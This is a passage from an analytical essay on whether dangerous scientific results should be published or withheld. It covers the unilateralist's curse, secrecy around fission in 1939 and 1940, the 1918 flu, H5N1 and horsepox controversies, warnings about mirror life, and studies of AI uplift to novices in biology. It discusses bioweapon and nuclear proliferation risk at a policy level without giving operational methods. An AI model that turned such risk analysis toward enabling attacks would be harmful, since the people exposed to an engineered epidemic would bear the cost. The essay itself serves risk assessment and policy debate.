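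Reducing the number of people who would misuse such knowledge would not help much either. He estimates that halving the number who would destroy civilisation, even if doing so greatly harmed them, would reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person, ten, a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number available helps only when the number required falls between the old total and the new one. Halving covers 0.3 of a tenfold step, and the range covers four steps, so the chance is about 7.5%.

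Bostrom sees surveillance as the only general protection against knowledge that anybody could use for an attack, and it would have to be close enough to catch people while they prepare. He describes a tag that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send continuous recordings to a computer. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, partly because he thinks people already know them. Delaying a paper for a year seems a small burden compared with this kind of surveillance.

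Bostrom treats the existence of a black ball as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would leave nearly 7 billion people alive. The urn could therefore contain several black balls, none of which would kill everyone.

A weakness of the urn metaphor is that inventions can change how dangerous other inventions are. A pathogen is less dangerous once there is a vaccine, so a ball that is black today might be grey after a later draw. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities that open and later close. These interactions give people a reason to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones.

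### The unilateralist's curse

A result stays secret only as long as everyone who knows it keeps quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this silence is unlikely to last even if all of those people have good intentions.

Suppose ten scientists independently discover the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks it over carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. In general, if *N* people each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

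| People who know | If each has a 10% chance of error | If each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

For ten scientists to keep a secret as safely as one, each would have to be about ten times as reliable, and stay that way. If each of the ten had a 1% chance every year of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one had done so after ten years would be 63%. A single publication would reveal the secret, however many times the scientists had chosen to keep quiet before.

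In the example, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or reckless and the group as a whole is not biased in favour of publishing. The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, given what the other bidders thought the item was worth.

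The 65% figure holds only if the scientists make their mistakes independently, but they would have read many of the same papers and might share blind spots. If they always agreed, the chance would be only 10%. The actual chance is probably between the two.

The curse is also much weaker when the danger is obvious. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate as the true value of an action plus a random error, typically about 1 in size. If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one person mistakenly acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. If the true value is −3, the chance with ten people is only about 1%. Few scientists would publish something if they could all see that it might kill everyone. The worrying cases are those in which experts disagree about the danger, as most did at first over mirror life.

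One of the paper's real examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied, much as information does when people copy it, and destroyed large areas of farmland. Australians have never managed to get rid of the rabbits.

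### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is for the ten scientists to compare their reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, and people who have made the same discovery separately may not know about each other. When the decision is whether to publish a dangerous result, explaining the result to more people also adds to the danger. Some disagreements will remain however long the scientists discuss them.

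Scientists who can't consult one another can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. A scientist who favours publishing should consider that her decision matters only if everyone else has decided against it, and ask what that would imply about her own judgement. Experienced bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever she estimates the value as more than zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, rising to about 1 if four could. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this is usually impractical, because people seldom reason so precisely or know how many others are in the same position.

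The scientists could instead agree on who decides, whatever each of them privately believes. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the ten decide, would cut the chance of a wrong publication from 65% to 10%. Under a majority vote, the chance that six or more would wrongly vote to publish would be about 1 in 7,000 if their errors were independent.

Requiring everyone's consent would make a wrong publication even rarer, but would also make it easier to block a good one. If publishing were a good idea and each scientist had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 65% chance that somebody blocked it.

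Voting also raises the question of who should vote. If only people able to do the work could vote, the ballot would exclude those who never learned how because they thought it was a bad idea. It might also let three people decide for millions. Deferring to the law avoids these difficulties within a country, but not between countries, since the most permissive government would then decide for the rest.

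Bostrom and colleagues also concede, against their own argument, that people who defied their peers brought about much of what we now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession.

They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence. Scientists today win prizes for being first, so they may no longer need that push. The historical record is also a poor guide to extinction, because it contains only the mistakes that humanity survived. Even if acting alone turned out well 99 times in 100, it could still be a bad policy for research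 results that might help someone kill everyone.

### What rediscovery does to a secret

Secrecy can fail without a leak if someone else makes the same discovery, so it achieves least in the busiest fields. If one other laboratory has a 10% chance each year of finding a withheld result, the result will stay unknown elsewhere for ten years on average. With ten such laboratories, the chance that at least one finds it in any given year is 65%, and the average falls to about a year and a half.

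Nuclear weapons followed this pattern. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that without the spies, the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s test of how much newcomers could work out alone. The Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified information, and asked for a credible design, which they produced. They had an advantage over the Manhattan Project because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. By then, keeping the details secret could not have hidden that fact.

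Bostrom argues that even if every dangerous technology is bound to arrive eventually, it can help to "buy a little time". New techniques are often hard to use at first, so for some years only specialists in a few laboratories could misuse them, and closer screening of those specialists would do some good. Eighteen months of secrecy would help a lot if a vaccine were a year away, but very little if nobody knew how to make one. Scientists sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else would have published it anyway. This may be true, but it overlooks the value of a delay, and if all ten scientists in the example reasoned like that, all ten would publish.

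### What publication leaves out

Reading about something is different from being able to do it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy it. Nobody has written down tacit knowledge, and perhaps nobody could, so people have to learn it by practice or from one another.

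MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this distinction to challenge the idea that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They studied how the weapons had developed and spread, drew on designers' recollections, and concluded that tacit knowledge was crucial. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, then in "an important (though qualified) sense" the weapons would have been uninvented. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

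In a newspaper article the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they argued that people could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons, and could regain them, but with more difficulty than is commonly supposed. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford making a similar point. The writer Jonathan Schell had argued that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world, and Ford replied that a country could still find it "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence.

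These arguments are compatible with Bostrom's. The information does stay in the world, as he says, but it isn't enough by itself to build a bomb. The three physicists at Livermore only had to produce a design. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, many kinds of specialist, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system, with the loss of skills as one part of it.

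Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons may be unusually easy to lose, though, because few people practise designing them and governments can end the work by closing a handful of laboratories. Biologists use many of the skills an attacker would need for medicine as well, so those skills will not die out. An editorial in Nature (2014) reported James Revill and Catherine Jefferson's argument that tacit knowledge in the life sciences is spreading rather than dwindling, because information technology makes it easier to share and so turns it into explicit knowledge. Software takes even less skill to pass on, because a copied program already works.

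### How far novices can get

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best direct evidence on tacit knowledge in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt a series of tasks that stood in for making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off. Neither group received any training except in safety and how to use AI.

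Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so all of them underestimated how hard the work would be.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, Hong and colleagues would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. There were signs of a modest benefit. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from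 0.7 to 2.6.

Both groups said YouTube helped them most, which makes sense if beginners learn practical skills better by watching than by reading. The AI group lost confidence in its assistants over the eight weeks, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

AI helps novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The gap between this result and that of the laboratory trial is roughly what one would expect if tacit knowledge were a real obstacle.

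Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They say people can put into words much of what a determined person needs, and cite a Norwegian extremist who managed the complicated chemistry for a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and concluded that such models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

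Their evidence shows that the models could give accurate instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them. Hong and colleagues tested this more directly, with newer models, and most beginners failed. But their volunteers worked for an hourly wage in four-hour sessions, and a fanatic might persist for years. Five of the 76 volunteers who had only public information succeeded, so if a thousand people tried under the same conditions, several dozen would probably succeed.

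The organisers helped participants by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that the results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves. None of the tasks involved designing a new pathogen, which anyone hoping to cause extinction would probably have to do.

A trained scientist already has much of the practical skill that the volunteers lacked and can tell good advice from bad, so a published result might supply the only missing piece. The need for tacit knowledge therefore gives the least protection against the people most capable of causing a catastrophe. This protection may also weaken with time, because published papers remain in the archives. If techniques become easier and machines take over more of the handiwork, many more people will be able to use a paper that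 few can use today.

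## What happened when dangerous results were published or withheld

The uranium physicists of 1939 and 1940 came closer than any later group of scientists to keeping a dangerous discovery secret. Biologists have faced similar decisions since 2005 and have mostly published.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He tried to interest other physicists in secrecy before news of the discovery of fission reached New York in January 1939, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists were cool towards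 the idea. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and the versions he was then considering were. They also found secrecy alien to science.

In early 1939, only two laboratories were doing the experiments that would show whether a chain reaction was likely, so they had to decide whether to publish the results. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot led a team in Paris. Szilard proposed secrecy because he feared a German bomb. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a bomb was unlikely.

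Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled saying that physicists in England, France and America should discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that it might be necessary to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on what to do. After weeks without a cable, the French team concluded that he had dropped the idea, and published its first result in March.

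The Columbia group had reached the same result independently. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised support.

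Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. His team thought nuclear power would come much sooner than a bomb, and the team might not get the money to develop it if others published first. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany. An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had announced the French result in February, so the result seemed to be public already.

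The team's next paper, published on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, wrote to their governments about it, and official research programmes followed.

The outbreak of war in September ended publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany, but not in the United States, which was still neutral. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940 and persuaded a few others to do the same. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement of carbon's suitability for a reactor, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. In June the *Physical Review* printed a revealing paper by two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

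Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors that month to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the rest privately. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American scientists published on fission, with no government involvement.

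The embargo may have mattered a great deal. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work in a reactor. They turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Fermi's measurement would have corrected this error, and Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany never put anything like America's resources into a bomb, so its project might well have failed anyway.

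Secrecy also had drawbacks. British and French physicists continued to see carbon as an unlikely choice too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Breit's committee had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the people in them feared the same enemy, and one editor handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. The secret also only had to last a few years to be useful. After the war, scientists who had worked on the bomb argued that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts.

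### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, after about a decade of work, government and university scientists published the full genome of the influenza virus that killed up to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A companion paper described how the reconstructed virus affected mice.

The scientists had not made the decision alone. According to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, all the reviewers, including the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, thought that the benefits of publishing far exceeded the risks. Late objections from government agencies and the health secretary nearly stopped publication.

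Ten days later Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called the decision "extremely foolish" in the New York Times. They had disagreed in 2000 over whether to give up dangerous technologies, but in *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) they agreed that publishing this genome was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb. One reason, which Joy had given in his earlier essay, was that making a virus doesn't require plutonium. They wanted the scientific insights published but the complete genome shared only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. Kurzweil also wanted the genome "un-published" and removed from the web (The Kurzweil Library, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*), but by then anyone who wanted a copy could have downloaded one.

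Other scientists defended the work as immensely important, saying it would help people identify dangerous viruses before it was too late and find ways to disable them (*Experts Unlock Clues to Spread of 1918 Flu Virus*, The New York Times, 2005).

No misuse of the genome has come to light in 21 years. The research has also helped defenders. In later experiments, a vaccine against the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice from the 1918 virus, which suggests that many people now have some immunity to it. Those experiments needed the reconstructed virus, but a few approved laboratories could have done them without a public genome, so they are better evidence for doing the research than for publishing all of it. Kurzweil and Joy had not objected to sharing the genome with approved scientists.

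### The H5N1 papers

The NSABB reached a different conclusion in 2011, when it reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half the people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza spreads among people. The US government had funded both projects.

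That December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. It wanted the world to know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which had been uncertain until then, but feared that somebody would use a full account to do harm. It also feared that the details would draw more laboratories into the field and make an accidental release more likely, according to Butler and Ledford (2012), in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*.

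Nature and Science, the journals concerned, agreed in principle. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that their one condition was that the government create a way to share the missing details. The government never did so for these papers. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended publishing both in full.

The board changed its mind on 30 March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. By then, members had seen revised manuscripts and unpublished evidence about the virus in the wild, and they received a classified security briefing at the meeting. The majority thought that nobody could misuse the revised papers in the near term,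 and that the findings might improve surveillance. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding information useful to public health.

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would allow misuse in the near term. They also doubted that it would help surveillance soon, because existing systems could not detect a dangerous new strain before it spread. Both sides had read the same manuscript and heard the same evidence, yet they disagreed about whether anyone could use the paper to cause harm, which is partly a factual question. A journal editor with no security briefing would presumably find that question even harder to answer.

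The director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the board's advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. The government soon relented, and both papers were published by the end of June, about six months after the board had asked for redaction.

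Influenza researchers suspended such experiments for a year, and the American government paused funding for some of them from 2014 to 2017. Nobody is known to have misused the papers. H5N1 has spread among American dairy cattle since 2024, and laboratories routinely check samples for changes that might help it adapt to mammals. This is roughly the benefit the majority hoped for, though it came more than a decade later, and the laboratories might have been able to do these checks with only controlled access to the details.

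Redaction could not have hidden that the experiments had worked, because that news was public before the board finished its first review. For a skilled virologist, it may have been the most useful part of the results.

### Horsepox

The next controversial paper had private funding, so the American government had less influence over it. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had synthesised horsepox, a virus that had apparently died out in nature. It is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before its eradication in 1980.

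The team informed a WHO committee on smallpox research in 2016. According to a case study by Berger (2024), the committee and American biosecurity experts feared that somebody might use the published methods to recreate smallpox, or that scientists might help a terrorist group do so, perhaps without knowing it.

No official body decided whether to publish the paper. Two leading journals had rejected it by August 2017, when Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) predicted that it would probably appear anyway. Several people wrote to journals asking them not to print it. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018, after its committee on such research agreed unanimously that the benefits, including possible improvements to vaccines, justified publication. A Science news report reposted by NEWS.am gives this account and quotes Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert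 at Johns Hopkins University, who called the decision "a serious mistake".

Critics of the horsepox synthesis pointed out that safe smallpox vaccines already existed. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, called the promised benefits "illusory" in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. Noyce and Evans replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that their work showed that probably no virus was beyond the reach of synthetic biology.

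Governments did need to know that, and a demonstration is more convincing than a prediction. But the team could have announced the result and left out the methods. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), an article in PLOS Pathogens, accepts that making the virus was physically harmless but questions whether disclosing the work was justified. It says the episode might prompt institutions to prepare for a pandemic or might bring one closer.

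Experts disagreed about how much the paper added. A member of the WHO committee said it described things he would not have known how to do, but other virologists saw no major technical advance in it.

A paper needs only one journal to accept it, so the refusals delayed publication only briefly. Lewis (2018) asks in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Two years later Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the company that had paid for the work, announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz writes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone reacted. Vaccinia is much less alarming, since doctors have long used it as a vaccine, but people may also have got used to such work.

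### Publicising mirror life

The 38 scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 had to decide whether to draw attention to a danger that did not yet exist. They feared a lethal organism that nobody could contain, and they published an article in Science together with a 299-page technical report on the evidence, as The Straits Times notes.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria estimated that building one would take at least ten years and a great deal of money. The people most likely to build one were well-meaning scientists, who could be persuaded to stop only if someone explained the danger to them. Publishing the warning also pointed out a possible weapon to anyone who wants to kill everyone, but they would face the same delay and expense. Szilard was in a worse position in 1939, because any explanation that convinced physicists in Paris might also have alerted physicists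 in Berlin, who could have acted on it at once.

This reasoning favours publicity when a technology is distant and expensive, but it weakens as the technology becomes easier to develop. It also supports publishing warnings more than technical details, because policymakers need to know that mirror bacteria might be lethal but not which obstacles to building them remain.

Since then, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board has issued its own warning, and scientists and regulators met in Singapore in September 2026, according to kz24.news. In November, RAND published Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), an introduction for officials who may never have heard of the subject. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing the creation of mirror organisms is proving harder than one might expect, even though nearly everyone opposes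 building them. One difficulty is deciding where research on mirror molecules should stop.

It is too early to tell whether the warning has delayed anyone, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now anyway.

### Sharing data through a gatekeeper

In 2005, Kurzweil and Joy asked for a way to share dangerous details only with approved scientists. In 2012, every NSABB member, including the six dissenters, agreed that such a system was badly needed. A paper on screening synthetic DNA orders, published in Science in October 2025, finally used one.

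Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the research team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and delayed publication until protective measures were in wide use. The team then consulted government agencies and other experts about what to release. Some wanted everything published so that people could check and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

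The team published the paper but gave the sensitive data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Scientists who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved scientists sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material.

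Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has provided an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. It believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access.

Under such a system, IBBIS can widen access later, which preserves some of the option value that full publication destroys, but it can't take the files back from people who already have them. Each approval slightly raises the risk that a scientist will leak the files or have them stolen. The committee might also favour well-known institutions over unknown but honest researchers. Controlled access also doesn't hide the general finding.

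Some researchers want to apply the same approach to the pathogen data that would most help an AI model design something dangerous. This would be easier for new data than for the large amount already in public databases.

### The rules in late 2026

In 2012 the NSABB said it was much better to deal with dangerous research early than to wait until a manuscript was ready. American policy now follows that advice. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) works mainly by denying funding for high-risk experiments, so that there is no result to publish or withhold. Recipients who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

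Wain-Hobson thinks the policy would rule out both the H5N1 experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. The policy also covers recreating extinct agents, which seems to include horsepox. But the ban applies only to federally funded research, and Evans worked in Canada with a company's money. The policy leaves private research to future regulation or legislation, although institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous work that others fund.

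The policy contains little about publication. Authors must describe the precautions they took and the status of their institution's review if a journal asks them to identify such research. Journals "should consider" setting up special review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Neither measure is required, so a team rejected by two journals can still submit its paper to a third.

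Funding conditions may have more effect on publication. Researchers whose work comes close to the prohibited categories must submit a risk-reduction plan, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) notes that these plans may cover what the researchers disclose in publications. The policy also counts information hazards among the harms that can make research unacceptable.

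Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. This exception is large because a design on a computer is already information. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the field. In a Nature article listed by Homeland Security News Wire in November, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose updating the rules on risky virus research to account for AI.

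*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that some infectious disease experts say the restrictions could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. The article said the policy would take effect in mid-November. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write its terms into grants and contracts, so it is too soon to judge the effect.

Published results can't be made secret again, so governments have also tried to control the materials needed to use them. A new American standard for companies that make DNA to order was due to apply from 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies must now judge an order by what the DNA would do, not just by whether it resembles something on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised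 them.

### Whether silence or publication helped

Of these cases, only the 1940 embargo can credibly be said to have delayed anyone. The H5N1 research was published after a six-month delay, and the horsepox research was published after journals had refused it. But these cases are not a fair sample. If a biologist found something terrible in 1990 and died without telling anyone, nobody would know to count it. The best-known cases are mostly ones in which secrecy failed or people argued about it in public, so they probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

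Delay also helps only if somebody uses the time. The 2025 team waited to publish until companies had better protection. In the H5N1 dispute, the scientists revised their papers and the board learned more, but nobody built the system that both journals had requested for sharing the details.

Publication has real benefits, but they seldom required full disclosure to everyone. Experiments with the 1918 virus needed a few laboratories, and H5N1 surveillance needs perhaps a few hundred. Fission is the clearest example of openness speeding up research. In an interview kept by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a member of the French team later described its relationship with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication", though readers in Germany could also benefit from the published work.

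### Why the absence of a disaster proves little

By late 2026, the 1918 flu genome had been public for 21 years, the H5N1 papers for more than 14 and the horsepox paper for nearly 9. No known epidemic had come from any of them.

| Yearly risk from each publication | Chance of no epidemic in 44 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 10% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 5% a year or more, but it can barely distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from no risk. Even a 0.1% risk would be serious. If the epidemic would kill ten million people, that risk would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year from each publication for as long as the danger lasted.

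The risk has probably also changed over time. In 2005 very few people could have used the 1918 genome. DNA has since become much cheaper to make, and AI systems can help with some of the work. Immunity and better vaccines reduce the risk, so the overall risk from a particular paper could be rising or falling.

The same figures don't support the claim that publication was reckless, since a risk of zero fits them slightly better than any other. They also provide almost no evidence about extinction. Neither the 1918 influenza nor smallpox came close to killing everyone, even when nobody had a vaccine. Even if one of these papers had led to the epidemic its critics feared, billions of people would have survived.

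## How publication changes the ranking

Publication affects the three risks by very different amounts, because a published result adds to the danger only if it gives someone what they lacked. Someone trying to engineer a pathogen may lack knowledge, which a paper can supply. Someone trying to build a self-replicating machine lacks a working assembler, and someone trying to build a superintelligence mainly lacks computing power. Neither of these can be obtained from a journal.

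### What a reader would still need

A trained virologist may lack only the knowledge needed to cause a catastrophe, so each paper on making a pathogen more dangerous can increase the number of people able to cause one. That number doesn't fall again, because medicine keeps training new biologists.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) imagines that it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection stays prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups could make the microbe, he would expect somebody to release it eventually, perhaps by accident, for blackmail, in a war or to end the world. Mirror bacteria, the subject of a warning seven years later, fit this description well.

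Nanotechnologists have little to publish yet that would help anyone do harm, because nobody can build what they have designed. A general-purpose assembler would change that. Someone with a paper about a virus must still do delicate work by hand, but an assembler would do that kind of work itself. Anyone with an assembler would then need little more than a design file to make a weapon, even if the file had been published decades earlier.

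Printed guns are a milder example of what could happen if people could download weapon designs for molecular factories. In May 2013 an American group put the files for a plastic pistol online, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then had the group take the files down, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The makers of molecular factories could design them to accept only approved files. But a single unrestricted factory could make others like itself, so every factory would have to be restricted from the start.

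In AI, the danger comes mainly from building and running the system, which still takes a data centre that few companies can afford. Published methods, though, help developers get more capability from the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a fifth as many for V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025 that scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index of general capability. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

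Better methods probably explain only part of that gain. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, but somebody has to pay for the larger model first.

Publishing a model's weights goes further than publishing methods, because it gives away the result of the training. Anyone who downloads the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model.

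### A model of many capable people

A calculation shows how much the number of capable people could matter in biology. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, and that 1.25% of catastrophes end in extinction. The one in a million is a guess, and the 1.25% comes from the XPT superforecasters' estimates for engineered pathogens (0.01% for extinction divided by 0.8% for catastrophe). With *N* capable people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*N*, and the yearly chance of extinction is 1.25% of that.

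| Capable people | At least one catastrophe in 75 years | Extinction in 75 years | Extinction if the first catastrophe ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 89% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

A narrow field might have 300 specialists, and 30,000 people might be able to do the same work once the methods were public and easier to use.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. With 300 capable people, the risk from pathogens is about 13 times lower than the superforecasters' figure for AI. With 30,000, it is seven times higher than that figure and close to the experts'. The risk from pathogens would equal the superforecasters' figure at about 4,000 people and the experts' figure at about 33,000.

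So publication could put biology first, but the bottom row also implies an 89% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity within 75 years. The superforecasters put that chance at 0.8% by 2100, which in this model corresponds to only about 110 capable people. Either one in a million is much too high for a group as large as 30,000, or the superforecasters were badly wrong.

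The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how likely each capable person is to cause one. If 300 people had been capable for the past 50 years, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a hundred times the figure in the model, there would still be a 22% chance that none had happened.

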